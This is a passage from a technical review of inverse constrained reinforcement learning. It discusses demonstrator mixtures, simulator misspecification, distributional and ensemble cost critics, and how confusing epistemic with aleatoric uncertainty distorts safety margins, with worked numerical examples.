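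Qadri and colleagues say that a sluggish robot also becomes too cautious if it uses the constraint learned from a moderately agile one, because its planner adds a second tube around the learned tube. This doesn't follow from their assumptions. They assume that the moderate robot's tube lies inside the sluggish robot's. If the sluggish robot starts outside its own tube, it can stay outside forever, which also keeps it out of the smaller tube. For example, a sluggish robot that starts braking at 1 m/s² from 2 metres away has 0.5 metres left when it has slowed to 1 m/s, while the constraint learned from the robot with stronger brakes requires only 0.125 metres at that speed.

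A double safety margin appears if the learner ignores speed. Suppose the demonstrators always travel at 2 metres per second, can stop within 0.5 metres, and turn away from the wall just before they would need to brake. A learner that records only positions marks a strip 0.5 metres wide along the wall as forbidden. A robot with the same speed and stopping distance would then leave another 0.5 metres to stop before the strip, so it would brake or turn a full metre from the wall.

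Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, to recover the failure set by collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. The resulting set can't be smaller than the tube of the most agile system, and it leaves out any state that even one constraint misses. If five learned constraints each independently miss 5% of the truly forbidden states, their intersection misses about 23%.

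Varying the dynamics also can't remove caution unrelated to them. Yang and Sibai note that if demonstrators deviate from the assumed controller where following it would have been safe, the learner adds the states they avoided to the constraint. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which introduced Gaurav and colleagues' method, similarly predicts that if the demonstrations are suboptimal, the method will learn a different constraint that makes them look optimal.

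This kind of caution may become apparent when avoiding Y requires a longer detour. Someone who would walk at most five extra steps to avoid passing beside Y will make a detour of two steps but not one of eight, while someone who obeys a rule will make both. But if the dislike is strong enough to justify every detour in the recordings, it looks exactly like a constraint.

### Two rules that look like carelessness

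Demonstrators who follow different rules can look like one careless demonstrator. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people may not enter X while carrying a load, but now half of the recorded walkers carry one and the recordings don't show which half. Fifty people take the four-step route through X, and fifty take the six-step detour.

A learner that assumes a single kind of demonstrator must account for the half who take the longer way. The noisy-demonstrator model then gives β = 0, so the learner infers that people choose at random and that X is allowed, when X is actually forbidden. The low β also makes the learner too confident that L, the cell on the eight-step route, is forbidden, when L is actually allowed. A learner that started at even odds assigns this a probability of over 95% after only eight walks that avoid L.

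More of these recordings cannot correct the error, because each contains a single choice, and an even mix of two fixed types of walker produces the same 50/50 odds as walkers choosing at random. Repeated walks by the same person would settle the question. The probability that someone makes the same choice on all ten of ten walks is 1 under fixed types and 1/512 under random choice. Longer walks also help, even if nobody knows who was walking. If a route passes three cells like X, a loaded walker avoids all three and an unloaded one enters all three, so each such recording multiplies the odds of fixed types over random choice by four.

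Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, use this kind of evidence. Their method, MMICRL, trains a network to estimate how often each type z visits each state-action pair. It then assigns a whole trajectory τ to the type with the highest probability:

$$p(z\mid\tau)=\frac{\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z)}{\sum_{z'}\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z')} .$$

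The method infers a separate constraint and trains a policy for each type of demonstrator, then repeats both steps. It assumes that the types behave differently, and it works only if they do.

Qiao and colleagues tested MMICRL on four simulated robots, each with two types that had to stay out of areas on opposite sides. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each type's policy violated its constraint.

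| Robot | One constraint for everyone | Types identified from single steps | MMICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100 / 50 | 25 / 93 | 0 / 0 |
| Ant | 0 / 67 | 34 / 37 | 0 / 0 |
| Swimmer | 79 / 100 | 73 / 100 | 55 / 28 |
| Walker | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 31 / 25 |

Using whole trajectories clearly helped, although there were only three random seeds and some rates varied widely between them. The violation rates for the last two robots are far too high for practical use. In another test, 20% of the trajectories were assigned the wrong type in the first round, and MMICRL mostly recovered.

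They also ran a preliminary test on German highway recordings, in which one type of car kept at least 20 metres from other cars and another type kept at least 40. The learned policies mostly kept these distances. But a driver who keeps 40 metres under a 20-metre rule would produce the same data as a driver under a 40-metre rule, so the test can't distinguish caution from a stricter constraint.

### Different rules or different preferences

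MMICRL explains differences between types by their constraints. Shah and colleagues make the opposite assumption in Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), where everyone shares the constraint C and the types differ in what they want. The probability of a trajectory is

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\frac{e^{R_k(\tau)}}{Z_k(C)}\,\mathbb 1[\tau\text{ respects }C],$$

where π_k is the share of type k, R_k is its reward, and Z_k(C) plays the same part as Z_C in the earlier model with one type. MOCI alternates between estimating which type produced each trajectory and updating the rewards and the constraint. It considers only unvisited cells as candidates for the constraint.

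For the walkers with and without loads, the two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions. MMICRL can infer that X is forbidden to one type. MOCI must allow X to everyone, because some people walked through it, and attributes the detours to a preference for the longer route. A robot that carries loads would then break the rule. Recording who carried a load would identify the groups, but it wouldn't show why the loaded walkers went around. To find that out, the learner again needs tasks in which the detour is much longer.

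In the main comparison, on a 5 × 5 grid without randomness, MOCI's mean squared error on the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods designed for a single type of demonstrator. However, an additional test suggests that separating the types contributed little to this gain. Over 50 repetitions with data from two types, MOCI's error was 0.0267 when fitted with one type and 0.0233 when fitted with two. The average log-likelihood per trajectory rose by only 0.033. For the 20 trajectories in the standard set-up, this gives a likelihood ratio of about two in favour of two types, without adjusting for the extra parameters. Even with one type, MOCI learns the rewards from the data, while the two baselines are given them, which may explain more of the difference.

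Pooling did little harm here because both types of demonstrator obeyed the same hard constraint. Neither entered the forbidden cells, so mixing their trajectories couldn't hide that pattern. The test doesn't cover demonstrators with different constraints.

MOCI can also infer a constraint where demonstrators merely share a dislike. It forbids a cell only if this raises the average log-likelihood per trajectory by more than a threshold d. With one type, if the model predicts that a fraction p of trajectories will enter an unvisited cell, forbidding that cell raises the average by −log(1 − p). The cell is therefore forbidden if p is above about 5% at d = 0.05, but only if p is above 86% at d = 2. A low threshold forbids places that people merely dislike, as Shah and colleagues warn, while a high one can miss real constraints.

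Because the threshold applies to the average, more demonstrations don't make it easier to meet. If p is 3%, the probability that a thousand trajectories would all avoid an allowed cell by chance is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, yet at d = 0.05 MOCI would still leave that cell unmarked. The user must also choose the number of types, K, in advance. If K is too small, MOCI combines different behaviours into one distorted reward, and if K is too large, it splits a single behaviour into redundant groups.

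### A simulator with the wrong floor

So far the learner has either known how often people slip or ignored it. But often it has a simulator that is somewhat wrong. In the table, the setting is the open floor again, and the learner knows the demonstrators' 1% limit. In every row, the demonstrators avoid the same five cells.

| Slip to each neighbour, real floor | Slip to each neighbour, simulator | Really forbidden | Inferred |
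|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Y | Y |
| 2% | 0.4% | Y | The four cells beside Y, perhaps also Y |
| 0% | 2% | Y and the four cells beside it | Y |

In the second row, the simulated risk in the four cells beside Y is too low to explain why people avoid them, so the learner has to forbid those cells. The smallest constraint that fits the demonstrations leaves out Y itself, because nobody can enter Y without crossing one of the four. The third row is more dangerous, because the learner mistakes four forbidden cells for a safety margin.

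The errors cancel as long as the agent plans with the same wrong simulator. In the third row, it expects slips, so it keeps a margin around Y and avoids all five cells. Correcting the simulator without relearning the constraint can make the agent less safe, because it no longer expects slips, drops the margin and walks through the four forbidden cells.

In *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024), Xu and Liu find that a mismatch between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Their method, AR-ICRL, trains the policy against an opponent whose interference represents the effects of wrong dynamics, then adjusts the constraint until the robust policy matches the demonstrations. They report that this works in discrete and continuous environments.

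The opponent makes sense as protection during deployment, but it also affects what the learner infers. On a dry floor, a learner that assumes an opponent pushes the agent sideways as often as in the third row would also explain the four cells as a margin. The agent stays safe if it uses the constraint together with the robust policy, but another planner given only the constraint might not. Assuming an opponent also models a slippery floor in much the same way as one whose slipperiness nobody has measured, so it doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

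Even when the constraint is correct, a policy that met it in training may violate it in deployment if the real dynamics differ, as Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*. For example, if each step beside Y has a 2% risk of slipping into it, a route with two such steps has 0.04 expected accidental entries, within a budget of 0.05. If the real risk is 5%, the route has 0.10, twice the budget.

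Reward inference is similarly sensitive. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that none of the standard models of demonstrators is robust to wrong transition probabilities or a wrong discount factor. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), limiting the possible rewards in advance can restore some robustness. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the learner's loss of performance by the distance between the two sets of transition probabilities, so a small mismatch can cause only a limited loss. An inferred constraint can change more abruptly. Y alone still explains the detours as the simulated slip risk falls from 2% to just above 1%, but not once the risk is below 1%.

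The obvious remedy is to measure how often steps slide, but the learner has no measurements for the cells that people avoid. If 80 of 1,000 recorded steps slide, the overall slip rate is 8%, give or take 1.7 percentage points, but the rate may differ in the avoided cells. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, by Benac, Sharma and colleagues, fills such gaps by assuming that the demonstrators are nearly optimal. If they avoid a cell that would otherwise be useful, the dynamics there are probably bad.

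Constraint inference uses the same avoidance as evidence of a rule. A learner that knows neither the dynamics nor the constraint can't treat that avoidance as full evidence about both. The recordings can't show whether people stay away because of the floor or because of a rule until someone tests the cells beside Y another way, for example by pushing a weighted box across them.

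## Does a distributional cost critic measure only chance?

An agent that has the right constraint still needs to know how often a route will violate it. UAICRL estimates this with a distributional cost critic, and Xu and Liu interpret the spread of the predicted costs as aleatoric uncertainty. That interpretation is correct when the costs are exact and the critic has enough data. It is much less reliable when the critic is trained on limited experience, and it fails in a different way when the cost comes from an inferred constraint.

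### Exact costs and plenty of data

Suppose the agent's next step leads to one of two cells with equal probability. The future cost is certain to be 0 from the first cell and 1 from the second. The distributional Bellman equation mixes these two distributions, so the future cost from the agent's current cell is 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25.

More generally, if the cost C of the present step doesn't depend on where the step leads, the total future cost Z(s) has the variance

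$$\mathrm{Var}\,Z(s)=\mathrm{Var}(C)+\gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\,Z(S')\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z(S')]\big)\Big).$$

The first term in the large brackets is the average variance left after the step, and the second is the variance of the successors' means. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 0.25. The amount of data doesn't appear in the formula. All the spread comes from random costs, random transitions and the policy's random choices.

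The policy's own randomness also contributes to the variance in cost. An agent that tosses a fair coin between a free detour and a step that costs 1 has a cost variance of 0.25, even on a floor where nobody slips. Learning more about the floor or the rule wouldn't remove that variance, but always taking the detour would. UAICRL's critic predicts costs for each state rather than each state-action pair, so the spread of its predicted costs includes this variance.

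Xu and Liu also looked at some trained critics on grids with a known constraint. Near the forbidden cells, the critics predicted costs with a larger mean and variance for moves with a higher risk of violation. At one such cell, an ordinary agent moved left, while the agent with the distributional critic moved diagonally to stay farther from the forbidden cells. These observations cover only a handful of cells, but they agree with the theory.

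### The proof of Proposition 1

Xu and Liu also offer a formal argument. Their Proposition 1 holds that the distributional Bellman equation captures the key components of aleatoric uncertainty, as measured by entropy. The equation in their main text correctly mixes the successors' distributions. The proof in their appendix, however, starts from a different one:

$$Z=\bar C+\gamma P^{\pi}Z.$$

Here Z and C̄ are lists with one random number for each state, and P^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. Multiplying by P^π averages the successors' costs instead of mixing their distributions. In the two-cell example, the average is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 with no spread, while the true variance is 0.25.

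The rest of the proof inherits the problem. Solving the equation for Z and simplifying the printed result gives

$$H(Z)=H(\bar C)-\log\big|\det(I-\gamma P^{\pi})\big| .$$

The last term is supposed to capture the effect of the transitions. We can test it on a floor with two cells and γ = 0.9.

| Where each step leads | Random? | Last term (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same cell | No | 4.61 |
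| Always to the other cell | No | 1.66 |
| To either cell with equal probability | Yes | 2.30 |

The term's value for the random floor falls between its values for the two deterministic floors, so the term doesn't measure randomness. If every cell has a fixed cost, the entropy H(C̄) is minus infinity, and so is the total, however slippery the floor is.

For any fixed list of costs, the solution to the averaged equation is the expected future cost from each state. If the list is random, the equation treats it as drawn once and kept for the whole run, so Z represents uncertainty about the expected cost when the costs are fixed but unknown. This is closer to epistemic uncertainty about the constraint than to randomness in the environment.

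The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, which trains its critic with the correct equation from the main text. The claim that a distributional critic can reflect random transitions also still holds, because the variance formula establishes it without using entropy. But even a correct proof would show only that the equation includes chance, not that chance is the only source of a trained critic's spread.

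### When the cost is itself a guess

In UAICRL, the critic learns from inferred costs. Suppose the demonstrations leave a 0.5 probability that X is forbidden. Each entry into X then has an inferred cost of exactly 0.5. On a dry floor, a critic that learns this cost perfectly predicts 0.5 with no spread, so CVaR is 0.5 at every level.

But X is either forbidden or not, so the true cost of entering it is 0 or 1. If the agent keeps the two possibilities separate, its cost distribution has half the probability on each, and the CVaR over the worst quarter is 1. The difference grows when the agent enters X repeatedly.

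| How the agent treats the doubt about X | CVaR at α = 0.25, one entry | CVaR at α = 0.25, ten entries |
|---|---|---|
| A certain cost of 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| A new draw of 0 or 1 at each entry | 1 | About 7 |
| One draw of 0 or 1 for the whole run | 1 | 10 |

The means are the same in all three rows, but only the last row is right for a fixed rule.

If a cell is forbidden with probability p, deliberately entering it once has a CVaR of p when the cost is averaged over the two possibilities (forbidden or allowed), and min(1, p/α) when they are kept separate. For p = 0.05 and α = 0.05, these values are 0.05 and 1. Averaging therefore understates the risk most when α is small, which is the setting meant for the most careful agents.

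The critic's spread leaves out the doubt about X, but it can include doubt that differs between cells. Suppose the agent slides left or right with equal probability, and both cells are allowed. Demonstrators have often crossed the left cell, so its inferred cost is 0, but none has crossed the right one, and its inferred cost is 0.5. The critic learns a variance of 0.0625, although neither slide can break the rule. This variance is epistemic, because a few demonstrations through the right cell could remove it.

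One remedy is to keep several candidate constraints, train a critic for each on the same policy, and pool the predicted distributions in proportion to the candidates' probabilities. The critics can train on the same recorded steps because only the cost labels differ. If two candidates are equally probable, and one critic's quantiles are all 0 while the other's are all 1, the pooled set is half zeros and half ones, so the CVaR over the worst quarter is 1. Averaging the two critics quantile by quantile instead gives 0.5 everywhere, which brings back the original error.

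### Limited data and moving targets

A critic's spread can also mislead when the costs are exact. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with little data the quantile estimates are uncertain, and their errors add to the spread. Suppose the future cost is certain to be 0.5, but a critic with four quantiles has seen few examples and outputs 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7. (This kind of network doesn't force the quantiles into order.) The variance of these outputs is 0.04, which comes entirely from the critic's errors and would be mistaken for risk if it were read as chance.

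Training also adds spread, because the critic learns from targets that depend on a changing policy. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, argues that policy updates exploit small errors in the critic, which makes the targets vary unpredictably even in a deterministic environment. Özalp counts this variation as aleatoric because it appears as irreducible noise in the critic's targets. By the definition used here, it is neither epistemic nor aleatoric uncertainty about the floor, because it would disappear if the policy stopped changing.

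Özalp's critic also models a narrower quantity than UAICRL's. It models only the randomness of the next step and replaces later costs with their expected value. Suppose the agent is certain to enter a wet cell on its next step, and from there has a one in ten chance of sliding into a forbidden cell, which costs 1. The total cost has a variance of 0.09, but the one-step variance is zero because the expected cost from the wet cell is always 0.1.

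Some researchers consider it an advantage that the spread contains both kinds of uncertainty. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) estimate the distribution of violation costs by replacing each observed cost with a small bell curve and adding the curves up. They suggest that the result captures both the randomness of the costs and the shortage of samples. In simulations, their robot reached its goal more often and collided less than risk-neutral versions did.

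However, if the width of the curves is fixed, the smoothing doesn't adjust for a shortage of samples. In one illustration the width is 0.3. If every observed cost is zero, the average over the worst tenth of the smoothed distribution is 0.53, whether there are three observations or ten thousand. This may also be why very large samples brought little further improvement in accuracy.

### An audit of learned risk

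One can check a critic directly by restarting a simulator from the same state thousands of times and recording what happens. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) did this for three standard distributional methods. QR-DQN predicts a fixed set of quantiles, C51 assigns probabilities to a fixed set of returns, and IQN can compute any quantile on request. Prasad trained 33 agents on three small arcade-style games and audited 49 states for each.

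The audit looks for states where the critic implies a trade-off between the two actions it ranks highest. For each state, it computes the average gap between matching quantiles of the two actions and subtracts the difference in their means:

$$\Delta(s)=W_1\big(Z(s,a_1),Z(s,a_2)\big)-\big|\mu_1-\mu_2\big| .$$

If one action always returns 0.5 and the other returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the result is 0.5. If one action is 0.2 better at every quantile, the result is zero, and no reasonable measure of risk would change the agent's choice. Prasad then took each action 2,000 times from the same state, following the agent's policy after each one. A claimed trade-off counts as refuted if it is larger than the simulated outcomes support at 95% confidence.

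Most of the strongest claims failed. The table gives the percentage refuted among the top 2% of each agent's claims.

| Method | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84 | 84 | 66 |
| C51 | 81 | 95 | 57 |
| IQN | 64 | 79 | 40 |

After correction for the number of tests, the audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. For QR-DQN, randomly shuffling the claims among the audited states gave a refutation rate of 81%, close to the actual 79%. The clearest failures came from Breakout states where the ball was already lost. In these states, all 2,000 futures gave the same return, but the critics predicted wide distributions, with implied trade-offs of up to 0.44.

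To check that the audit could detect real risk, Prasad built a corridor where the agent chooses at each step between a safe reward and a gamble with the same mean. The audit confirmed 143 of 147 states (97%), and the other four had no real trade-off. The critic's estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. So a distributional critic can learn real risk when the risk is large and plainly visible in its input.

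The false spread doesn't fit either category well. It isn't chance, because it appears where every future is identical. It also isn't the kind of ignorance that more experience reduces, since the refutation rate in Breakout was 81% after 500,000 training steps and 83% after three million. The false spread also varied between training runs, and other runs on the same game typically reproduced less than 4% of a strong claim. Prasad attributes it to the training process, including the changing policy that Özalp describes.

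Acting on these critics gives mixed results. In states where the two actions really differed in risk, an agent using QR-DQN's CVaR at the worst tenth picked the safer action 81% of the time in Breakout, 34% in Seaquest and 52% in Asterix, compared with 44%, 63% and 48% for an agent using only the mean. Prasad found no way to tell from the critic alone whether CVaR would do better than the mean. Training with CVaR didn't help, and rescaling the claims reduced the refutations only by shrinking the claims until they no longer identified any real trade-off.

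The audit is limited as evidence about constraint inference because it covers rewards, not costs, in small games where the risk seldom depended on which of the two best actions the agent took. It also tests differences between actions, so a critic could fail it and still predict the overall spread from a state fairly well. The audit is a July 2026 preprint by a single author, who describes two earlier versions that gave convincing but wrong results. In one, the copied simulator repeated the same "random" future every time. A replication with costs would be valuable, especially for rare violations, which fall somewhere between these games, where the choice of action seldom affected risk, and the corridor, where it obviously did.

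### Ensembles of critics

If false spread differs between networks, comparing networks should help to expose it. Clements and colleagues train two critics, A and B, as approximate samples from a posterior over network parameters. For quantiles y_i, their estimates are

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A-y_i^B)^2\big],\qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}=\mathrm{cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\,y_i^B\big).$$

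Suppose the second critic in the earlier example outputs 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. The covariance is then zero and the epistemic estimate is 0.04, so the method correctly attributes the whole spread to epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) gives the same split for larger ensembles.

This split can detect disagreement between critics that the variance formula in the first section misses. Suppose one critic predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability and the other predicts exactly 0.5. Their means agree, so the earlier formula gives an aleatoric variance of 0.125 and an epistemic variance of zero. Clements and colleagues' estimates are zero for the aleatoric variance and 0.125 for the epistemic variance, because the critics disagree about whether the route's cost is random.

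However, their split relies on the errors of different quantiles being unrelated. UAICRL's critic fits a curve that always rises from the lowest quantile to the highest. Two such critics would both have rising quantiles even before training, so their covariance would be positive, and the method would count part of their epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric.

Clements and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with a cliff, where wind had a 5% chance of blowing the agent off the ledge. The ledge path had an expected return of 4.8, while the safe path returned a guaranteed 4. Over 30 runs, cautious agents learned to take the safe path with either estimate of chance, but those that used the spread of a single critic took longer to find it and fell more often while learning. This is good evidence that mixing epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty can do harm, though the grid had only ten cells.

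*SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) combines an ensemble's predictions into one measure of risk. Its composite risk takes the CVaR within each model, then the CVaR of those results across models. The paper compares this with averaging the models' CVaRs. The table adds the CVaR of all outcomes pooled together and uses α = 0.25 throughout.

| What the models predict | Average of the models' CVaRs | CVaR of pooled outcomes | Composite risk |
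|---|---|---|---|
| Half predict a certain violation, half predict none | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter predict a violation one time in four, the rest predict none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The average of the models' CVaRs is never higher than the pooled figure. In a test with mixtures of 100 bell curves, Eriksson and colleagues found that the average understated the pooled risk and that composite risk came closer. Composite risk can also overstate the pooled risk fourfold, as in the second row, because it takes the worst quarter twice. On a simulated highway, their agents crashed less often than several alternatives, including Clements and colleagues' method and a version of their own method that used the average.

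Ensembles didn't fully solve the problem in Prasad's audit. Averaging the quantiles of five critics reduced the share of refuted claims from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The correlation with the true trade-offs stayed close to zero. If independent errors were the only problem, averaging should have brought the estimates closer to the true trade-offs than it did. Either the critics share some errors, or these games had too little real risk to find.

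A more recent paper, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), trains several quantile cost critics and treats their disagreement about each quantile as epistemic uncertainty. Its method, COX-Q, uses this disagreement to explore optimistically. If two critics put a high quantile of the cost at 0.2 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so with a weight of 1 on the standard deviation, the exploring agent assumes a cost of 0.2. The agent is therefore bolder where the critics disagree, although a separate rule limits how far exploration may raise the expected cost. This makes sense for collecting data, but a deployed agent should be more cautious where the critics disagree.

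In simulated driving at an intersection, COX-Q crashed in 12 of 2,000 test runs, compared with 18 for the closest alternative and 183 for the worst. During training it had 1,123 collisions and off-road events at the intersection, compared with 3,589 for the closest alternative. In an overtaking task, the two methods had 99 and 97 collisions, but the alternative ran out of time in 887 runs, while COX-Q never did. Each method had only one training run on these tasks.

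Good driving doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate is right, and Li and colleagues name its reliability as their main limitation. All the critics learn from the same pool of mixed quantiles, which may make them agree about situations that none of them was trained on. In navigation tasks with rare costs, they also found that all the critics underestimated the cost early in training, a shared error that doesn't show up as disagreement.

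### Evidential critics

Running several networks takes time, which matters for a robot that must check every action before moving. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore considers evidential networks alongside dropout, ensembles and deep kernel learning. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions, so a single network gives both a prediction and an estimate of how well the data support it.

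Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, apply this to safety. Their critic takes a state and an action and outputs four numbers: a predicted risk m (on a log-odds scale), a strength of evidence ν, and two numbers a and b that describe the noise. The epistemic variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{b}{\nu\,(a-1)} .$$

If either the predicted risk or this variance is above a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and steers the robot back to a safer position.

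With both thresholds, a real robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector succeeded in 83% of final tests and averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour training session. With the risk threshold alone, it succeeded in 66% and averaged 32. On two simulated tasks, adding the uncertainty threshold reduced unsafe events by 34% and 14%. The evidential critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble. On unfamiliar set-ups, its uncertainty estimates scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.89 for the ensemble and 0.62 for dropout.

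Shithil and Liu also checked whether the epistemic estimate falls with more data. They trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 trajectories from one region where the task often failed, and the epistemic variance on separate trajectories fell with each increase. An epistemic estimate should behave this way, at least when the new data come from the same region.

The value of the epistemic variance is harder to trust. The main part of the training loss depends only on the predicted distribution of outcomes, and quite different strengths of evidence can give the same distribution. With a = 3, the pairs ν = 1, b = 1 and ν = 10, b = 1.82 predict identical outcomes, but their epistemic variances are 0.50 and 0.09. A second term in the loss distinguishes such pairs by penalising strong evidence wherever the prediction is wrong, so the epistemic variance depends on the weight of that term as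 well as on the amount of data. Bengs and colleagues raise much the same objection to networks that output Beta distributions.

The critic also passes only its mean risk from one step back to the previous one. If it has little uncertainty about where a step leads but a lot about what happens after that, the epistemic variance of the step can still be low. Clements and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which measures uncertainty about the one-step target, not the total return.

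### Applying the remedies to inferred costs

None of these four methods used inferred costs in its published tests. Clements et al. and Eriksson et al. used rewards, COX-Q took its costs from the simulator, and SEVI used safety labels from the simulator or from recorded failures on the robot. Shithil and Liu also set their thresholds with 50 successful and 50 failed runs, which a learner with only safe demonstrations can't do because it has no failed runs. Among the methods discussed here, only UAICRL trains a distributional critic on inferred costs, and it trains only one such critic.

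Adding an ensemble of critics to UAICRL wouldn't capture uncertainty about the costs themselves. If five critics all receive a cost of 0.5 for entering X, they will all learn 0.5, with no spread and no disagreement. The more often the agent enters X in training, the more closely they will agree. An evidential critic would likewise treat each entry as further evidence for 0.5. Both methods can detect ignorance about what follows from the costs, but they treat the costs as given.

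The ensemble therefore has to begin with the constraint, and each candidate constraint needs at least one critic of its own. Two critics per candidate would be better, because disagreement between critics that share a constraint would indicate training error, and the remaining disagreement between candidates would indicate doubt about the constraint. Prasad's restart test would also work here without the true constraint. Each candidate assigns a definite cost to every simulated run, so one can compare each critic's predictions with the costs under its own candidate.

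## What confusing the two does to cautious behaviour

An agent that confuses epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty can still make a sensible first decision, because that decision depends only on the combined uncertainty. The mistake becomes visible when more demonstrations arrive or the amount of noise changes.

Suppose a robot has to drive past a forbidden strip. Its wheels drift sideways at random, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. It also has to infer where the strip begins, and after n useful demonstrations its estimate has a standard deviation of 12/√n cm. If both errors are normal and independent, a margin of two standard deviations leaves a 2.3% risk of crossing the edge:

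$$m(n)=2\sqrt{3^2+\frac{12^2}{n}} .$$

The table compares this margin, in centimetres, with the margins that two robots would use if they confused the two kinds of uncertainty. One treats all of the initial spread as drift, and the other treats all of it as uncertainty that shrinks with more demonstrations.

| How the robot treats the spread | 1 demonstration | 16 | 144 | 1 demonstration, drift switched off |
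|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, as a mixture | 24.7 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| All as chance | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 0 |
| All as missing knowledge | 24.7 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 24.7 |

All three robots start with the same margin. After 144 demonstrations, the robot that treats epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric still keeps almost four times the distance it needs from the edge. The robot that makes the opposite mistake keeps too little distance and has a 26% risk of crossing the edge.

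A designer can look for these errors by varying the number of demonstrations and the simulator's noise separately. If the margin stays the same after many more demonstrations but disappears when the noise is turned off, the agent has probably treated epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. If the margin doesn't change with the noise setting and keeps shrinking towards zero with more data, the agent has made the opposite mistake. The extra demonstrations have to pass close to the edge, because even a correct margin won't shrink if they contain no information about where the edge is.

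### Doubt as a fixed price

An average can also hide ignorance. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, warn that a high-reward path can attract an agent even if some of its steps have a feasibility of only about 0.5.

Suppose the shortcut through X is worth 1.5, a violation has a cost of 1, and the penalty weight is 2. If the inferred cost of X is 0.5, the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each entry and takes the shortcut. On a dry floor, making the agent more risk-averse changes nothing, because a certain cost of 0.5 has the same CVaR at every level. An agent that kept "forbidden" and "allowed" as separate possibilities would switch to the detour once α fell below two thirds, because the penalty on CVaR would then exceed 1.5.

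As another check, the designer can turn off the noise, lower α step by step, and watch the agent's route past a cell whose status is in doubt. If the route never changes, the doubt may not be reaching the policy as risk. UAICRL would probably fail this check, since its policy receives a single inferred cost for each action.

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, which came after UAICRL, does pass uncertainty on to the policy. It learns a distribution of rewards from people's preferences and uses CVaR to train a cautious policy. But if each step draws a new reward from that distribution, as in the usual distributional Bellman equation, the method treats persistent uncertainty about the reward as independent randomness at each step. This can badly understate the worst case, as the hundred-trip example shows.

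### Useless requests and oversized boundaries

Treating chance as ignorance can also make an agent ask for demonstrations that can't help. Suppose the robot has to pass through a gap that leaves room for a margin of only 5 cm, and it requests demonstrations until its measured margin is small enough. Drift alone requires 6 cm, so the robot will keep asking forever when it needs better wheels or a wider gap. If it separated the two kinds of uncertainty, it would find that 24 demonstrations bring the part due to missing knowledge below 5 cm, while the total is still 7.7 cm.

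To catch this, the designer can have the agent predict how much each new demonstration will reduce its uncertainty and compare that with the actual reduction. If uncertainty repeatedly falls less than predicted, this suggests that what remains is due to chance or that the demonstrations are of the wrong kind. A demonstration of a different task can help the designer tell which explanation is right.

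The other symptom is a forbidden area that is too large. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that when a path's feasibility is the product of its steps' feasibilities, a single unfamiliar step can make the whole path look unsafe. If the chance of a slip is 1% per step, 63% of hundred-step paths contain at least one slip. If each slip leads to a harmless but unfamiliar state with a feasibility of 0.05, all of those paths get a feasibility of 0.05 or less.

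The designer can check whether noise from slipping has ended up in the constraint by learning it twice, once from demonstrations on a dry floor and once from demonstrations on a slippery one. If the true rule is the same on both floors but the inferred forbidden area is larger on the slippery one, the constraint includes some of the noise. A planner that then allows for slips again will double the margin.

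### UAICRL on grids

Xu and Liu designed UAICRL to prevent such problems and tested it on grids, simulated robots and a highway. They compared it with VICRL and three simpler methods, GACL, BC2L and ICRL. GACL adds a penalty to the reward wherever a classifier labels the agent's behaviour as unlike the demonstrations. BC2L uses a binary classifier as the constraint. ICRL here means the original neural-network method of Malik, Anwar and colleagues.

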